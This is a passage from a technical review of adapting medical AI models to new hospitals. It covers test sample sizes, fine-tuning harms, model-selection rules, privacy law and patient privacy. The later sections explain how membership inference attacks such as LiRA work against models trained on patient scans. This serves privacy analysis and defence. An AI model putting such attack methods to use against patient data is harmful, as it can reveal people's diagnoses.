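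"Few-shot" can also mean very different numbers of cases. *Multi-lingual Multi-institutional Electronic Health Record based Predictive Model* (2026) uses the term for fine-tuning on 10% of a hospital's training data, which at a large hospital could be thousands of patients.

### The size of a local test

How many patients a test needs depends on how precise the answer has to be. El Jurdi, Varoquaux and Colliot (2023), in *Confidence Intervals for Performance Estimates in Brain MRI Segmentation*, show that a simple formula works well for outlines. The 95% confidence interval for the mean Dice score is approximately

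$$\text{mean}\pm 1.96\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where n is the number of test patients and σ is the standard deviation of their individual scores. For brain tumours, El Jurdi and colleagues measured a σ of about 0.12. A hospital that wants to know the mean to within 0.05 either way therefore needs

$$n=\left(\frac{1.96\times 0.12}{0.05}\right)^2\approx 22.1$$

or 23 patients. To know it to within 0.02, the hospital would need 139. The hippocampus, a small structure that networks outline more consistently, had a σ of only 0.028 and would need far fewer.

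Twenty-three cases is probably too few for a model that has just moved to a new hospital. Models with lower average scores tend to vary more between patients, which raises σ. The formula also assumes independent cases, so 23 slices from three patients don't count as 23 cases. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (André, Heitz and colleagues, 2026) reports that a typical segmentation task needed about 50 cases for an interval with a total width of 0.1, the same precision as in this example. Many published tests use fewer. El Jurdi and colleagues found a median of 25 cases in a survey of 3D segmentation papers from 2022.

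A hospital that only wants to know whether adaptation helped may need fewer patients. It can run the original and adapted models on the same patients and apply the formula to the differences in Dice scores. These differences often vary less than the scores themselves, because a difficult scan tends to lower both models' scores.

Classification takes more patients than outlining, about 250 for an interval of the same width in André and colleagues' typical case. An outline can be right in some places and wrong in others, so each outlined scan gives more information about the model than a diagnosis, which is either right or wrong. With ten test cases, the typical interval for classification was about 0.5 wide, wide enough to include both a useless model and a perfect one. The intervals were least reliable when one class was much rarer than the other.

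For rare outcomes, the number of positive patients again matters more than the total. In *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015) recommend at least 100 patients who have the outcome, and ideally 200 or more. At a prevalence of 2%, a hospital would need about 5,000 patients to find 100 with the outcome. SickKids had 92 cases of severely low sodium, so it would fall short even if it used all of them for testing.

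Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, regard such rules as a starting point and prefer a calculation for each model. Their example is a model that predicts which COVID-19 inpatients will deteriorate, which 43% of them did. Estimating its AUROC with a confidence interval 0.1 wide takes 347 patients, and checking that its predicted risks match what happens takes 949. With only 100 patients, a perfectly accurate model could appear badly wrong, and a group with a predicted risk below 5% might seem to have a true risk of up to 30%. *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models* (2025) applies the same targets to this model but requires a 90% chance of meeting them, which raises the number to 1,181.

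Compared with these figures, the difference between zero and 20 training labels is small. A hospital that labels enough cases to test a classifier properly has usually labelled more than few-shot adaptation needs. It could label the test cases first, test the unchanged model on them, and label more for training only if the model does poorly.

### Needs by approach

The table gives the number of local cases each approach needs for adaptation. Testing requires additional cases, and roughly the same number for every approach. Testing outlines takes about 50 patients, testing a common diagnosis takes about 250, and testing a rare one takes at least 100 patients who have the condition.

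| Approach | Unlabelled cases | Labelled cases for adaptation | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, unchanged | none | none, unless the alarm threshold needs resetting | may fail at the new site |
| Adaptation without labels | from one scan to a few dozen images | none, but 5 to 25 help in choosing a version | most evidence on batch size comes from ordinary photographs |
| Few-shot, outlines | none | 5 to 20 slices for a model that has failed | single runs, with patients shared between training and test |
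| Few-shot, diagnosis | none | 12 or more, balanced between classes | small average gain, and positive cases are hard to find |
| Pretrained health-record model | a large local archive | about 128, half of them positive | varies widely with the outcome |
| Local fine-tuning | none | hundreds to thousands of patients | few studies vary the number |

The few-shot figures for outlines are the least certain, and one well-designed study could improve them considerably. It would count patients instead of slices, keep each patient in either the training set or the test set, and repeat the experiment at each number of labelled patients with many different samples. It would use models that still work reasonably well at the new hospital, since a hospital is most likely to consider these. It would also need to cover the range from 20 to a few hundred labelled patients, where a hospital has to choose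 between stopping at a handful of labels and building a dataset for fine-tuning. For diagnosis, the researchers would have to report how many patients were positive at each sample size and how many records were searched to find them.

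## When adaptation makes the model worse

Adapting a model on a dozen labelled images can leave it worse than before. In the 13 classification transfers that Gu and colleagues tested, full fine-tuning made ten models worse, one of them by 0.510 AUROC. Retraining only the head made six worse, none by more than 0.067. A hospital makes a harmful replacement when it swaps its original model for an adapted one that does worse on unseen local cases. The cause can be bad training or a bad choice between models, and with so few labels the choice is as unreliable as the training.

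### Learning the cases instead of the hospital

Suppose a hospital labels six patients with a disease and six without, and the encoder returns 1,024 features for each. To keep the arithmetic simple, let every feature be a yes-or-no trait that half of all patients have and that has nothing to do with the disease. The chance that a given trait happens to separate the two groups perfectly is 2/2¹², or 1 in 2,048. The chance that at least one of the 1,024 traits does so is

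$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{2048}\right)^{1024}\approx 0.39$$

Training on the 12 cases cannot distinguish such a coincidence from a real sign of the disease, so it gives the coincidence weight. This is overfitting, in which the model learns those patients instead of the site. With 20 patients in each group, the chance of such a coincidence drops to about two in a billion. If training can also change the encoder, the network can build new features from the pixels, and the number of possible coincidences is no longer limited to 1,024.

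Training fewer weights reduces this risk but also limits what the model can learn. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* cites a CT model whose balanced accuracy was 0.804 after full fine-tuning on all the labels, compared with 0.779 for a classifier trained on frozen features. With fewer labels, the fully fine-tuned model's performance fell more than the classifier's.

### Keeping the model near its starting point

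The simplest precaution is to freeze most of the weights. If θ⁰ is an original weight and δ is the change that training makes to it, then

$$\theta_i=\theta_i^{0}+m_i\,\delta_i$$

where m is 1 for a trainable weight and 0 for a frozen one. Head retraining and partial fine-tuning work this way. LoRA restricts the form of the change instead.

A penalty lets every weight move but charges for the distance. Training then minimises

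$$L_{\text{local}}(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i\omega_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^{0})^2$$

in which λ sets the strength of the penalty and ω can protect some weights more than others. In elastic weight consolidation, which *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting* (2025) describes, ω is larger for weights that mattered for earlier tasks. EATA's penalty has the same form. Take a single weight that starts at 1, and suppose that the local cases alone would put it at 3, with a loss of (θ − 3)²/2. With ω = 1 and λ = 3, it settles at 1.5.

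A hospital can also fine-tune freely and then average the old and new weights:

$$\theta=(1-\alpha)\,\theta^{0}+\alpha\,\theta^{\text{new}}$$

With α = 0.25, the weight in the example is again 1.5. Trying another α takes no further training. However, averaging two networks' weights can give different results from averaging their predictions. For example, a tiny network might multiply its input by one weight and then by another. With weights 1 and 3, or 3 and 1, it triples the input, but with the average of the two sets, 2 and 2, it quadruples it. The method therefore works best when the two sets of weights are close together.

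Early stopping ends training before the weights reach the values that fit the local cases best. With a learning rate of η, the weight in the example after t steps is

$$\theta_t=3-2\,(1-\eta)^t$$

so with η = 0.1 it has reached 1.54 after three steps. In this example, the penalty, the average and the early stop all end in nearly the same place. In a real network they can differ, because some weights move much faster than others.

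Each of these tools has a setting to choose, and the natural way to choose it is to test the options on labelled cases kept out of training, which leaves fewer cases to learn from. For partial fine-tuning, Gu and colleagues trained on all the labelled cases when they had five, but held some back for early stopping when they had 20, which may be why their method sometimes returned the original model.

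### Distorted features

Full fine-tuning can damage a model even if the local labels are correct and the encoder was already good. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) proved this for a simple two-layer network in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*.

In a small example of this argument, the correct answer is x₁ + x₂, where x₁ and x₂ measure two signs of a disease. The encoder computes b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, and both weights start at the correct value of 1. The head multiplies the encoder's output by v, which starts at 0. No patient in the local training set shows the second sign, so x₂ is always 0 there.

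Retraining only the head moves v to 1, and the model is right for everyone. Full fine-tuning moves v and b₁ together until their product is 1, which happens at v = 0.79 and b₁ = 1.27. Nothing in the data pulls on b₂, so it stays at 1. The model now computes

$$x_1+0.79\,x_2$$

It fits every training case exactly, yet it underrates the second sign by 21%. Stopping earlier would not have helped, because v was even smaller at every earlier step. Training the head first does help, because once v reaches 1 the errors are zero and further training does not distort the encoder.

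Kumar and colleagues compared the methods on ten shifts between collections of everyday images. On new images like the training set, accuracy averaged 83% with a retrained head and 85% with full fine-tuning. On images unlike the training set, it averaged 66% with a retrained head and 59% with full fine-tuning. Training the head first and then the whole network was more accurate than full fine-tuning alone, by one point on the familiar kind of image and ten points on the unfamiliar kind. Full fine-tuning could still be more accurate than retraining the head on unfamiliar images if the original features were poor or the two collections were very similar.

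The medical evidence is more limited. In *Ultrasound Vision-Language Alignment via Contrastive Learning* (2026), models fully fine-tuned on ultrasound and then adapted with 1% of the labels had an AUROC of only 0.533 for breast images and 0.560 for liver images. Linear heads on the same features reached 0.764 and 0.869, so the features still contained useful information that a few labels were not enough to extract. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* says that updating every weight may cause distortion, which should be tested for. The patients most at risk are those unlike the local sample, such as people with a rare form of the disease or anyone scanned on a machine installed later.

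### Forgetting earlier data

Adaptation can also make a model worse on the kind of data it was first trained on. *Data Efficiency and Transfer Robustness in Biomedical Image Segmentation* (2025) describes a cell-outlining network whose Dice score on its original kind of image fell from 0.855 to 0.080 after fine-tuning on tissue images. Training on both kinds of image together largely avoided the loss, but a hospital that has the finished model without its original training data cannot do that.

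A model can still forget earlier tasks when only a few of its weights are trained. *Sparse Spectral LoRA* (2026) tuned a medical image–text model on one dataset and then on pathology questions. The model's performance on the first dataset fell by more than 50% with ordinary LoRA and by 5% with the paper's own variant. Forgetting also depends on which weights are trained. *What to Preserve, Where to Adapt* (2026), a study of gynaecological scans, found that adapting only the layers near the narrow middle of a segmentation network mostly preserved the earlier task but taught the network little of the new one. Adapting more layers improved performance on the new task but sharply increased forgetting.

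These experiments changed the type of image or the task, which is a bigger change than moving between hospitals. *Dual-Alignment Knowledge Retention for Continual Medical Image Segmentation* (2025) is closer to a move between hospitals because it trains a network to outline the same structure in one dataset after another. Its method is designed to prevent forgetting, but the paper's measure of lost performance on earlier datasets was still 4.68 points for the optic disc.

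Forgetting is not inevitable either. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting* found almost none in an object detector that learned to recognise fruit, although its weights changed a great deal. When Filiot and colleagues fine-tuned ten pathology models to ignore differences in stains and scanners, eight rose in overall ranking on a general set of tests and one fell. However, this was robustness training by a developer rather than a hospital fitting a model to its own slides.

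Some hospitals can accept forgetting, because they will never see the source hospitals' patients. Forgetting becomes a problem when patients arrive with scans from elsewhere, or when several hospitals adapt the same model in turn.

### Gains on average, losses for some patients

If accuracy rises by 3 points for 90% of patients and falls by 10 points for the other 10%, the average still rises by 1.7 points. The Korean hospital's X-ray network showed this pattern across diseases. After fine-tuning, it was better at detecting three findings but no longer detected pneumonia. The same can happen across patient groups, and a small sample will often miss it. If a group makes up 10% of patients, a random sample of 12 patients has a 28% chance of including none of them.

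*Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models* (Gupta, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) measured how the choice of adaptation affects such gaps. The team froze RAD-DINO, the encoder behind CheXLoc and SentZero, and trained three kinds of classifier on it for eight findings: a linear head, one with an added small network, and one with an added module of 37.8 million weights that draws on four of the encoder's layers. The large module had the highest AUROC for every finding. For pneumonia it scored 0.855, compared with 0.791 for the linear head.

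As the classifiers became more powerful, the only gaps between groups that tended to shrink were those between frontal and side views. With the large module, differences by race narrowed for lung lesions but were consistently larger for pneumonia.

Gupta and colleagues found that a model whose features reveal less about race does not necessarily treat groups more equally. The version that used only early layers carried the least information about race and had the largest performance gaps. All the X-rays came from the Boston collection MIMIC-CXR, so the study tests the choice of classifier, not a move to another hospital. *FairDomain* (2024) reports that fairness between patient groups deteriorates significantly when the imaging technology changes, so a gap may already exist before anyone adapts the model. Whether the gap appears before or after adaptation, the hospital has to measure performance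 in each group directly.

### Twelve cases cannot rank two models

Suppose a hospital tests a model on six patients with a disease and six without. For a true AUROC of A, with m positive and n negative cases, a standard approximation to the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)+(m-1)(Q_1-A^2)+(n-1)(Q_2-A^2)}{mn}},\qquad Q_1=\frac{A}{2-A},\quad Q_2=\frac{2A^2}{1+A}$$

If A is 0.80, the standard error is 0.13, so a measured score anywhere from 0.67 to 0.93 would be unremarkable. The average gain from adaptation in Gu and colleagues' classification study was only 0.027. The hospital would need about 110 patients of each kind to bring the standard error down to 0.03, which is still slightly larger than that gain.

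The more candidate models a hospital tests, the more the highest score tends to overestimate that model's true performance. If five models all had a true AUROC of 0.80 and their errors were independent, the highest measured AUROC would average around 0.95. The hospital would then pick a model that scored highest by chance and expect far too much of it.

As with Dice scores, running both models on the same patients makes the comparison more precise. The standard error of the difference between two scores is

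$$\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2-2\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2}$$

where σ₁ and σ₂ are the two standard errors and ρ is the correlation between the errors. If both standard errors are 0.13 and each model is tested on different patients, ρ is 0 and the result is 0.18. On the same patients, with a correlation of 0.9, it is 0.06. That is a threefold improvement, but still twice the gain the hospital is trying to detect.

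### Requiring evidence of improvement

Gu and colleagues tested how much a stricter rule for choosing a model helps. They repeated their 13 classification transfers with four different draws of labelled images, which made 52 decisions, each based on 12 to 18 labels. One rule was to take the model with the highest AUROC on the labelled images. The stricter rule, used by MedAdaptAgent, was to keep the original model unless there was evidence that the new one was better. They applied both rules to the same candidate models and labels.

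| Rule | Mean AUROC on unseen images | Harmful replacements | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 0.827 | 13 of 52 | 0.343 |
| Evidence of improvement | 0.839 | 9 of 52 | 0.184 |

For each labelled image, the program calculates how much more probability the new model gives to the correct answer than the original does. It resamples these gains 2,000 times and accepts the new model only if the average gain is positive in about 90% of the resamples. For most candidates, the average gain must also be at least 0.005. If a fine-tuned classifier has fewer than six held-out images, its score must instead be 0.05 higher than the original's.

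The stricter rule did better on all three measures, but the difference in harmful replacements could be chance. Even if the two rules disagreed about harm in only four decisions and all four favoured the stricter rule, a split that lopsided would occur by chance one time in eight. The 52 decisions also reuse the same 13 transfers, so they are not independent.

The test can also miss harm, because a model can give more probability to correct answers on average and still rank patients worse. Suppose the original model scores two sick patients at 0.50 and a healthy one at 0.45, while the adapted model scores the sick patients at 0.90 and 0.40 and the healthy one at 0.45. The average probability given to the correct answer rises by 0.10, but AUROC falls from 1 to 0.5. Gu and colleagues also set the thresholds by hand and used the same labels to guide the search and make the final choice. They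 describe the thresholds as heuristics that do not guarantee a limit on the risk of harm.

The choice of adjustment depends heavily on which images the hospital happens to label. The program's choice changed across the four draws in 12 of the 13 transfers. In one draw for a chest X-ray model, an adapted version looked better than the original on the 12 labelled images but scored 0.617 on unseen images, where the original scored 0.788.

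A cautious system can also reject an adaptation that helps. MedAdaptAgent rejected a much better version of the public U-Net for CT without contrast because it had only two scans to confirm the gain.

With only two scans, any threshold for adopting an update risks accepting a useless one or rejecting a useful one. Suppose the gain in Dice varies between patients with a standard deviation of 0.10. If a hospital requires an average gain of at least 0.05 on two scans, it has a 24% chance of adopting a useless update and a 24% chance of rejecting one that truly adds 0.10. Raising the threshold to 0.10 cuts the first chance to 8% but raises the second to 50%. With ten scans and a threshold of 0.05, both chances are about 6%.

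A hospital may reasonably prefer a less cautious policy than MedAdaptAgent's. In the main classification comparison, always retraining the head harmed six models, compared with three for MedAdaptAgent, but retraining gave a slightly higher mean AUROC and its largest loss was smaller.

### Falling back on a default

A hospital can combine models instead of choosing between two. *AutoAdapt* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, October 2026) blends the predictions of several adapted models and shifts the blend towards a simple default when the evidence is weak. The method works with bedside signals such as heart tracings, sometimes combined with health records. It has not been tested on images.

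AutoAdapt builds "recipes", each of which specifies a source model, how many of its weights to update, how to use the local patients and which inputs to include. It scores each recipe on local patients left out of that recipe's training, then gives every recipe a weight. The final weights are

$$w=\rho\,\tilde w+(1-\rho)\,e_{\text{default}}$$

where w̃ is the blend that the local evidence favours, e puts all the weight on the default recipe, and ρ runs from 0 to 1. If the default gives a patient a risk of 0.20, the blend gives 0.60 and ρ is 0.25, the patient's risk is 0.30. The value of ρ depends on the number of positive patients, how often the blend beats the default in resampled data, and whether its advantage survives leaving out any one positive patient. With a single positive patient, AutoAdapt always kept the default.

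The researchers adapted models trained on one intensive-care database, MIMIC-III, to another, ALOTT, with 64 labelled patients per task, half of them positive. Over six tasks, AutoAdapt's mean AUROC was 0.701, compared with 0.656 for LoraHub, the next best method, and 0.655 for plain full fine-tuning. AutoAdapt led on five of the six.

However, Wang and colleagues developed AutoAdapt on ALOTT, so its design may suit that dataset better than it would suit a new hospital. The same concern applies to their most striking result, which comes from another database, MIMIC-IV. With only one to six positive patients per task, AutoAdapt scored 0.877 and the best baseline scored 0.585. Simple pairings of a source model with a classifier averaged between 0.505 and 0.626 on MIMIC-IV, so such a large gain is hard to explain. The result should be reproduced on data that was not used to design the method.

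### Choosing without labels

The obvious way for a hospital without labels to choose a model is to pick the most confident one. Gu and colleagues tested this on ten segmentation transfers, with versions of each model adapted by Tent, SAR, EATA or resetting batch statistics. They also tried choosing with a score that combines confidence with the size and fragmentation of the outline, and with a vision-language model that compares outlines visually.

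| Rule | Models replaced | Made worse | Mean Dice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the original | 0 of 10 | – | 0.483 |
| Most confident model | 9 of 10 | 5 | 0.460 |
| Combined score | 8 of 10 | 4 | 0.460 |
| Vision-language model | 3 of 10 | 1 | 0.496 |
| Agreement between the signals | 2 of 10 | 0 | 0.502 |

Confidence fails as a signal because Tent, SAR and EATA all train the model to be confident, whether or not it is right. Requiring several signals to agree was safer here, but it led to only two replacements. In classification, the program's label-free rule harmed four of 13 models and left the mean AUROC almost unchanged, at 0.809.

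In *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms*, Cygert, Sójka and colleagues (2024) also found that a model's confidence is a poor guide for choosing settings such as the learning rate. On one collection of damaged photographs, the unadapted network was 53.6% accurate. The adaptation method Tent reached 60.2% with its best setting, but only 5.3% with the setting that gave the most confident predictions. Using 100 labelled images to choose the setting raised this to 59.2%, and choosing this way usually gave an accuracy within a percentage point of the best setting's. But on a collection of drawings, paintings and photographs, even Tent's best setting scored 52.2%, below the unadapted network's 54.7%. In such cases, labels can prevent harm only if keeping the original model is one of the options.

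Other rules look for signs of accuracy beyond confidence. DEV, which You, Wang and colleagues introduced in *Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2019), estimates a model's error at the new site from labelled source images. The general idea is to give more weight to source images that resemble the target's:

$$\text{estimated error}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p_{\text{target}}(x_i)}{p_{\text{source}}(x_i)}\;\text{loss}_i$$

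A source image counts three times if images like it are three times as common at the target hospital as at the source hospital. This method requires source data and assumes that both hospitals would label the same image the same way.

DEV was one of the 13 rules that Xiong and colleagues tested. A rule could be useful for one adaptation method and misleading for another. On one transfer, the rank correlation between one rule's scores and true accuracy was 0.88 among models adapted by one method and −0.42 among models adapted by another. Under many of the rules, the chosen model was worse than an unadapted one.

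In *Towards Practical Algorithm Selection for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Medical Imaging*, the same group (Xiong, Gallée and colleagues, 2026) then proposed a rule based on agreement. They use each of the 13 rules to select a model from every adaptation method. They average the selected models' predictions to get a provisional answer for each image, then pick the model that agrees with those answers most often. Over seven transfers, the models picked this way averaged 84.5% balanced accuracy, compared with 81.5% for those picked by the best single rule and 90.8% for the best available models.

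This is progress, but agreement cannot correct a mistake that most candidates share. In the group's larger study, averaging the nominees this way gave 55.1% on one transfer between X-ray collections, while the best single rule reached 74.9%. The agreement study did not include that transfer. It also reports no results for unadapted models, so it does not show how often adaptation made a model worse.

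*When is Test-Time Adaptation Identifiable From Unlabeled Evidence?* (Jhawar and Wang, 2026) shows that part of the problem has no solution. If two equally likely sites look identical in everything a rule can observe but need opposite decisions, any rule will be wrong at least half the time. More unlabelled images of the same kind do not help.

In a less extreme case, adaptation fails because disease is more common at the new site. Suppose a model's scores are normally distributed, with a mean of −2 for healthy patients and 2 for sick patients and a standard deviation of 1 in each group. The original site has equal numbers of each, and the model classifies patients who score above 0 as sick. At a new site, the average score rises from 0 to 1. If this is because a different scanner raises every score by 1, moving the threshold to 1 cuts the error rate from 8.0% to 2.3%. But if the scanner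 is the same and 75% of patients are sick, the same move raises the error rate from 2.3% to 11.9%. A rule that uses only the average score cannot distinguish these two situations, though one that uses the full distribution of scores might.

Even the order of the images can matter. Jhawar and Wang presented 36 sets of everyday images in two orders, one shuffled and one with similar classes close together. For 33 of the 36 sets, the best choice among four adaptation methods and the original model changed with the order.

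### Counting harmful replacements

Most studies report the average change after adaptation, but a hospital deciding whether to adapt also needs to know how often adaptation makes a model worse, and by how much. With 20 labels, MedAdaptAgent replaced eight of ten segmentation models and harmed none. Eight replacements are too few to show that harm is rare, because even if the true rate of harm were 31%, all eight would be harmless about 5% of the time. Ruling out a rate above 5% with 95% confidence would take 59 replacements, all harmless.

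A convincing test would be prospective. Researchers would fix the adaptation method, selection rule and thresholds in advance, then apply them at many hospitals that had no part in the design. Each hospital would run the original and adapted models on the same new patients without letting either affect care, as the London sites did with the mammography model. Clinicians would label enough of those patients to compare the two models, both overall and within patient groups. The researchers would then report every case in which following the rule meant adopting a worse model, how much worse it was, and every case in which it meant rejecting a better one.

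## What adaptation reveals about patients

Adapting a model can expose the patients whose scans the hospital labels. A model usually behaves slightly differently on cases it learned from, and someone who detects the difference can work out who was in the training set. The risk depends on what the hospital sends out and what the adapted model retains.

### What leaves the hospital

| Approach | What leaves the hospital | What the model keeps from local patients |
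|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model on the hospital's computers | nothing | nothing |
| Unchanged model on a vendor's computers | every image the model reads | nothing, unless the vendor trains on the images |
| Adaptation on unlabelled images, on site | nothing | new averages or small weight changes, until a reset |
| Labelled examples in a prompt | the examples and the new image, if a vendor runs the model | nothing in the weights |
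| Few-shot adaptation or fine-tuning, on site | nothing, unless the hospital shares the model or its scores | changed weights, sometimes stored features |
| Federated learning | repeated updates to the weights | a shared model that learned from every hospital's patients |

Prompting a model with example images can send out more of them than it seems. In the diabetic retinopathy test with Gemini, each request contained the new photograph and 20 labelled ones, which the program picked from a pool of roughly 460. The examples vary from patient to patient, so a clinic that worked this way could eventually send out most of its pool. The small wound models avoid this problem because they run on a laptop.

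Some few-shot methods keep a direct trace of each labelled patient. Tip-Adapter stores the features of every labelled image as part of the model. SS-Text+ adds them to the text prompt, so if a class has a single labelled example, its weights before the method's final adjustment are

$$w=t+\frac{v}{K}$$

where t is the encoded prompt, v is the patient's features and K is the label budget. Anyone who has these weights and the text encoder can compute t and subtract it, which leaves the patient's features apart from a scale factor. The features are not the scan itself. But a person who already has a copy of the scan can run it through the image encoder and check for a match.

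### European and US privacy law

In the European Union, Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids processing health data unless an exception applies, such as medical diagnosis, the provision of care or scientific research with safeguards. A hospital that sends images to a vendor also needs a contract under Article 28 that binds the vendor to the hospital's instructions. The same rules cover patient examples in a prompt, but these are harder to justify because Article 5 limits processing to the data a purpose requires, and the examples come from patients other than the one being diagnosed. Training on site avoids sending data to a vendor, but it still involves processing health data, so the hospital needs a legal basis.

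In the United States, the Privacy Rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) lets a hospital share patient information with a vendor that signs a business associate agreement. The hospital can use its own records for treatment and for operations such as quality improvement without asking each patient. Research generally requires the patient's authorisation or a waiver from a review board. The rule does not apply to data the hospital has de-identified, either by removing 18 kinds of identifier or by having an expert determine that the risk of identification is very small.

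Neither law mentions model weights, but the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2024), which brings together Europe's national privacy regulators, addressed them in an opinion. It holds that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, and that regulators should assess each claim of anonymity case by case. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data about the training patients directly from it is insignificant, and so is the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, on purpose or by accident. Both assessments must consider "all the means reasonably likely to be used".

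According to Mondaq's *Unwrapping the EDPB's guidance on AI models and data protection*, the extraction condition covers membership inference, which means working out whether a given person's record was in the training data. IAPP's *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models* adds that the organisation responsible for the data has to demonstrate anonymity with evidence. A European hospital therefore has to test adapted weights before sharing them freely, or else treat them as personal data, and the same probably applies to the updates it sends in federated learning. HIPAA has no equivalent test for weights, though expert determination seems closest. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing the GDPR's definition of personal data, so hospitals need to check which wording is in force.

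### How membership inference works

An attacker who already has a patient's scan, perhaps from another clinic or a data breach, may want to know whether a model was trained on it. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025), which tests health-record models, notes that such an attack requires prior knowledge of the person and that detecting their data in the training set does not alone prove a privacy risk. But it can reveal a diagnosis. If a clinic adapted its model only on patients with dementia, an attacker who learns that a person's scan was used also learns that the person has dementia.

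The strongest widely used attack is the likelihood ratio attack, or LiRA. The attacker trains many imitations of the hospital's model on similar data and includes the patient's scan in half of them. Each imitation reports its confidence in the scan's correct label. These values form two bell curves, one for imitations that learned from the scan and one for those that did not. The attacker then obtains the real model's confidence and computes

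$$\frac{p(\text{confidence}\mid\text{scan in training data})}{p(\text{confidence}\mid\text{scan not in training data})}$$

Suppose the curves have means of 4 with the scan in the training data and 2 without it, on a scale where higher means more confident, and both have a standard deviation of 1. A value of 4.5 from the real model is then about 20 times as likely if the scan was in the training data as if it wasn't.

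The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of training patients the attack identifies, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of other people it flags by mistake. The attacker's advantage is the TPR minus the FPR, which is zero for guessing. Researchers focus on low false-positive rates because an attacker who rarely flags outsiders can be fairly sure about the people they do flag. *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) argues that this measure also fits the GDPR's "reasonably likely" standard and recent guidance from the UK's privacy regulator.

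### The square-root law

Tobaben, Ito and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Dataset Properties on Membership Inference Vulnerability of Deep Transfer Learning*, worked out how the attacker's advantage depends on the number of training examples per class, S. They started with a simple classifier that averages the features of each class, like the prototypes in few-shot adaptation. Adding one patient moves the average by an amount proportional to 1/S. The average also varies at random with who else is in the sample, and this variation shrinks only in proportion to 1/√S. The attacker has to detect the patient's effect against that random variation, and the ratio of the two is proportional to 1/√S. For large S,

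$$\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}\approx\frac{a}{\sqrt{S}}$$

where a depends on the patient and on the chosen false-positive rate. Four times as many examples per class therefore halve the advantage.

For example, suppose that with 100 examples per class, including a certain scan shifts the model's score by 0.2 standard deviations. At a false-positive rate of 10%, the attack succeeds 14.0% of the time, an advantage of 4.0 percentage points. With 400 examples, the shift is 0.1 and the advantage is 1.9 points. With four examples, the shift is a full standard deviation and the advantage is 28.9 points. The approximate law gives only 18 points here, so it understates the risk to this few-shot model.

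The researchers then attacked real classifiers. They trained new heads on a frozen vision transformer for several image collections, including Patch Camelyon, a set of small images of lymph node tissue, and ran LiRA with 256 imitation models. The advantage fell roughly as the theory predicts, especially at the higher false-positive rates. It tended to rise with the number of classes, though less regularly. The fitted law also predicted the risk well for a different encoder and for models with retrained normalization layers, but it underestimated the risk for networks trained from scratch.

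Bai, Pradhan and colleagues (2025) found the same decline for most of the attacks they compared in *Empirical Comparison of Membership Inference Attacks in Deep Transfer Learning*. The exception was an attack that uses the model's weights and every training record except the one being tested. On Patch Camelyon with many examples per class, it did considerably better than LiRA. A hospital that publishes its model's weights may therefore face a greater risk than one that only returns scores, although few attackers would know all the other records.

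### How many examples would protect patients

Differential privacy provides a yardstick for these results. A training method is differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one record and any set of possible outcomes O,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in O]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in O]+\delta$$

where M is the training method and δ is a very small allowance for failure. With ε = 1, including a patient can make any outcome at most about 2.7 times as likely, apart from δ. An attack with a false-positive rate of 10% can then identify at most about 27% of the training patients.

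Tobaben and colleagues estimated how many examples per class an ordinary two-class model would need before LiRA did no better than such a bound allows:

| Bound | Average, FPR 0.1 | Average, FPR 0.01 | Average, FPR 0.001 | Worst-placed individual, FPR 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 1 | 160 | 2,700 | 19,000 | 7 million |
| ε = 0.5 | 1,100 | 16,000 | 88,000 | 260 million |
| ε = 0.25 | 5,400 | 69,000 | 320,000 | 5.5 billion |

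The largest numbers are extrapolated far beyond the data, and reaching them would guarantee nothing, because someone may invent a better attack. A model actually trained with ε = 1 would also be much harder to attack than the bound suggests.

Even so, few-shot models are trained on far fewer cases than any number in the table. Fine-tuning on a larger dataset helps only for the common classes. The knee model in Guangzhou had about 320 training images per grade on average, which reaches only the smallest number in the table. The Korean X-ray network had ten cases of pneumonia among 3,031 images, so those ten patients may have been much more exposed than one would expect from the total.

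Averages also hide the patients who are easiest to identify. On Patch Camelyon, an attacker's advantage against the most exposed image fell as the amount of data grew, with an exponent of about −0.27 instead of −0.5, so halving the advantage takes about 13 times as much data instead of four times as much. *Memorisation bias in medical AI* (2026) cites earlier work by Knolle and colleagues in which attacks on some patients were almost always right.

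*Memorisation bias in medical AI* also reports a risk that involves no attacker. Training on a patient's old records shifted the model's predictions on that patient's future records, even when the patient's health had changed. According to the paper, people who contribute data could be misdiagnosed later. This matters particularly for local adaptation, because a hospital's labelled patients are likely to come back. The hospital could use the original model to read those patients' later scans.

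### Weaker attacks under realistic conditions

LiRA assumes that the attacker knows the model's design, training method and settings, as well as the size of the training set and the kind of data it contained. The attacker also needs the model's confidence scores, not just its answers. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier tests made the attack look stronger than it is. In those tests, the target models were overconfident about their training data, the attackers set their thresholds using that same data, and half of all candidates were members of the training set.

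The LiRA attack identified fewer training images when models were trained with standard precautions against overfitting, such as varying the images and randomly switching off parts of the network. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small everyday photographs, it identified 10.3% of the training images without these precautions and 2.7% with them, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Starting from a pretrained network as well reduced the share to 0.5%. The model also became more accurate, so a hospital would not have to give up accuracy to take these steps.

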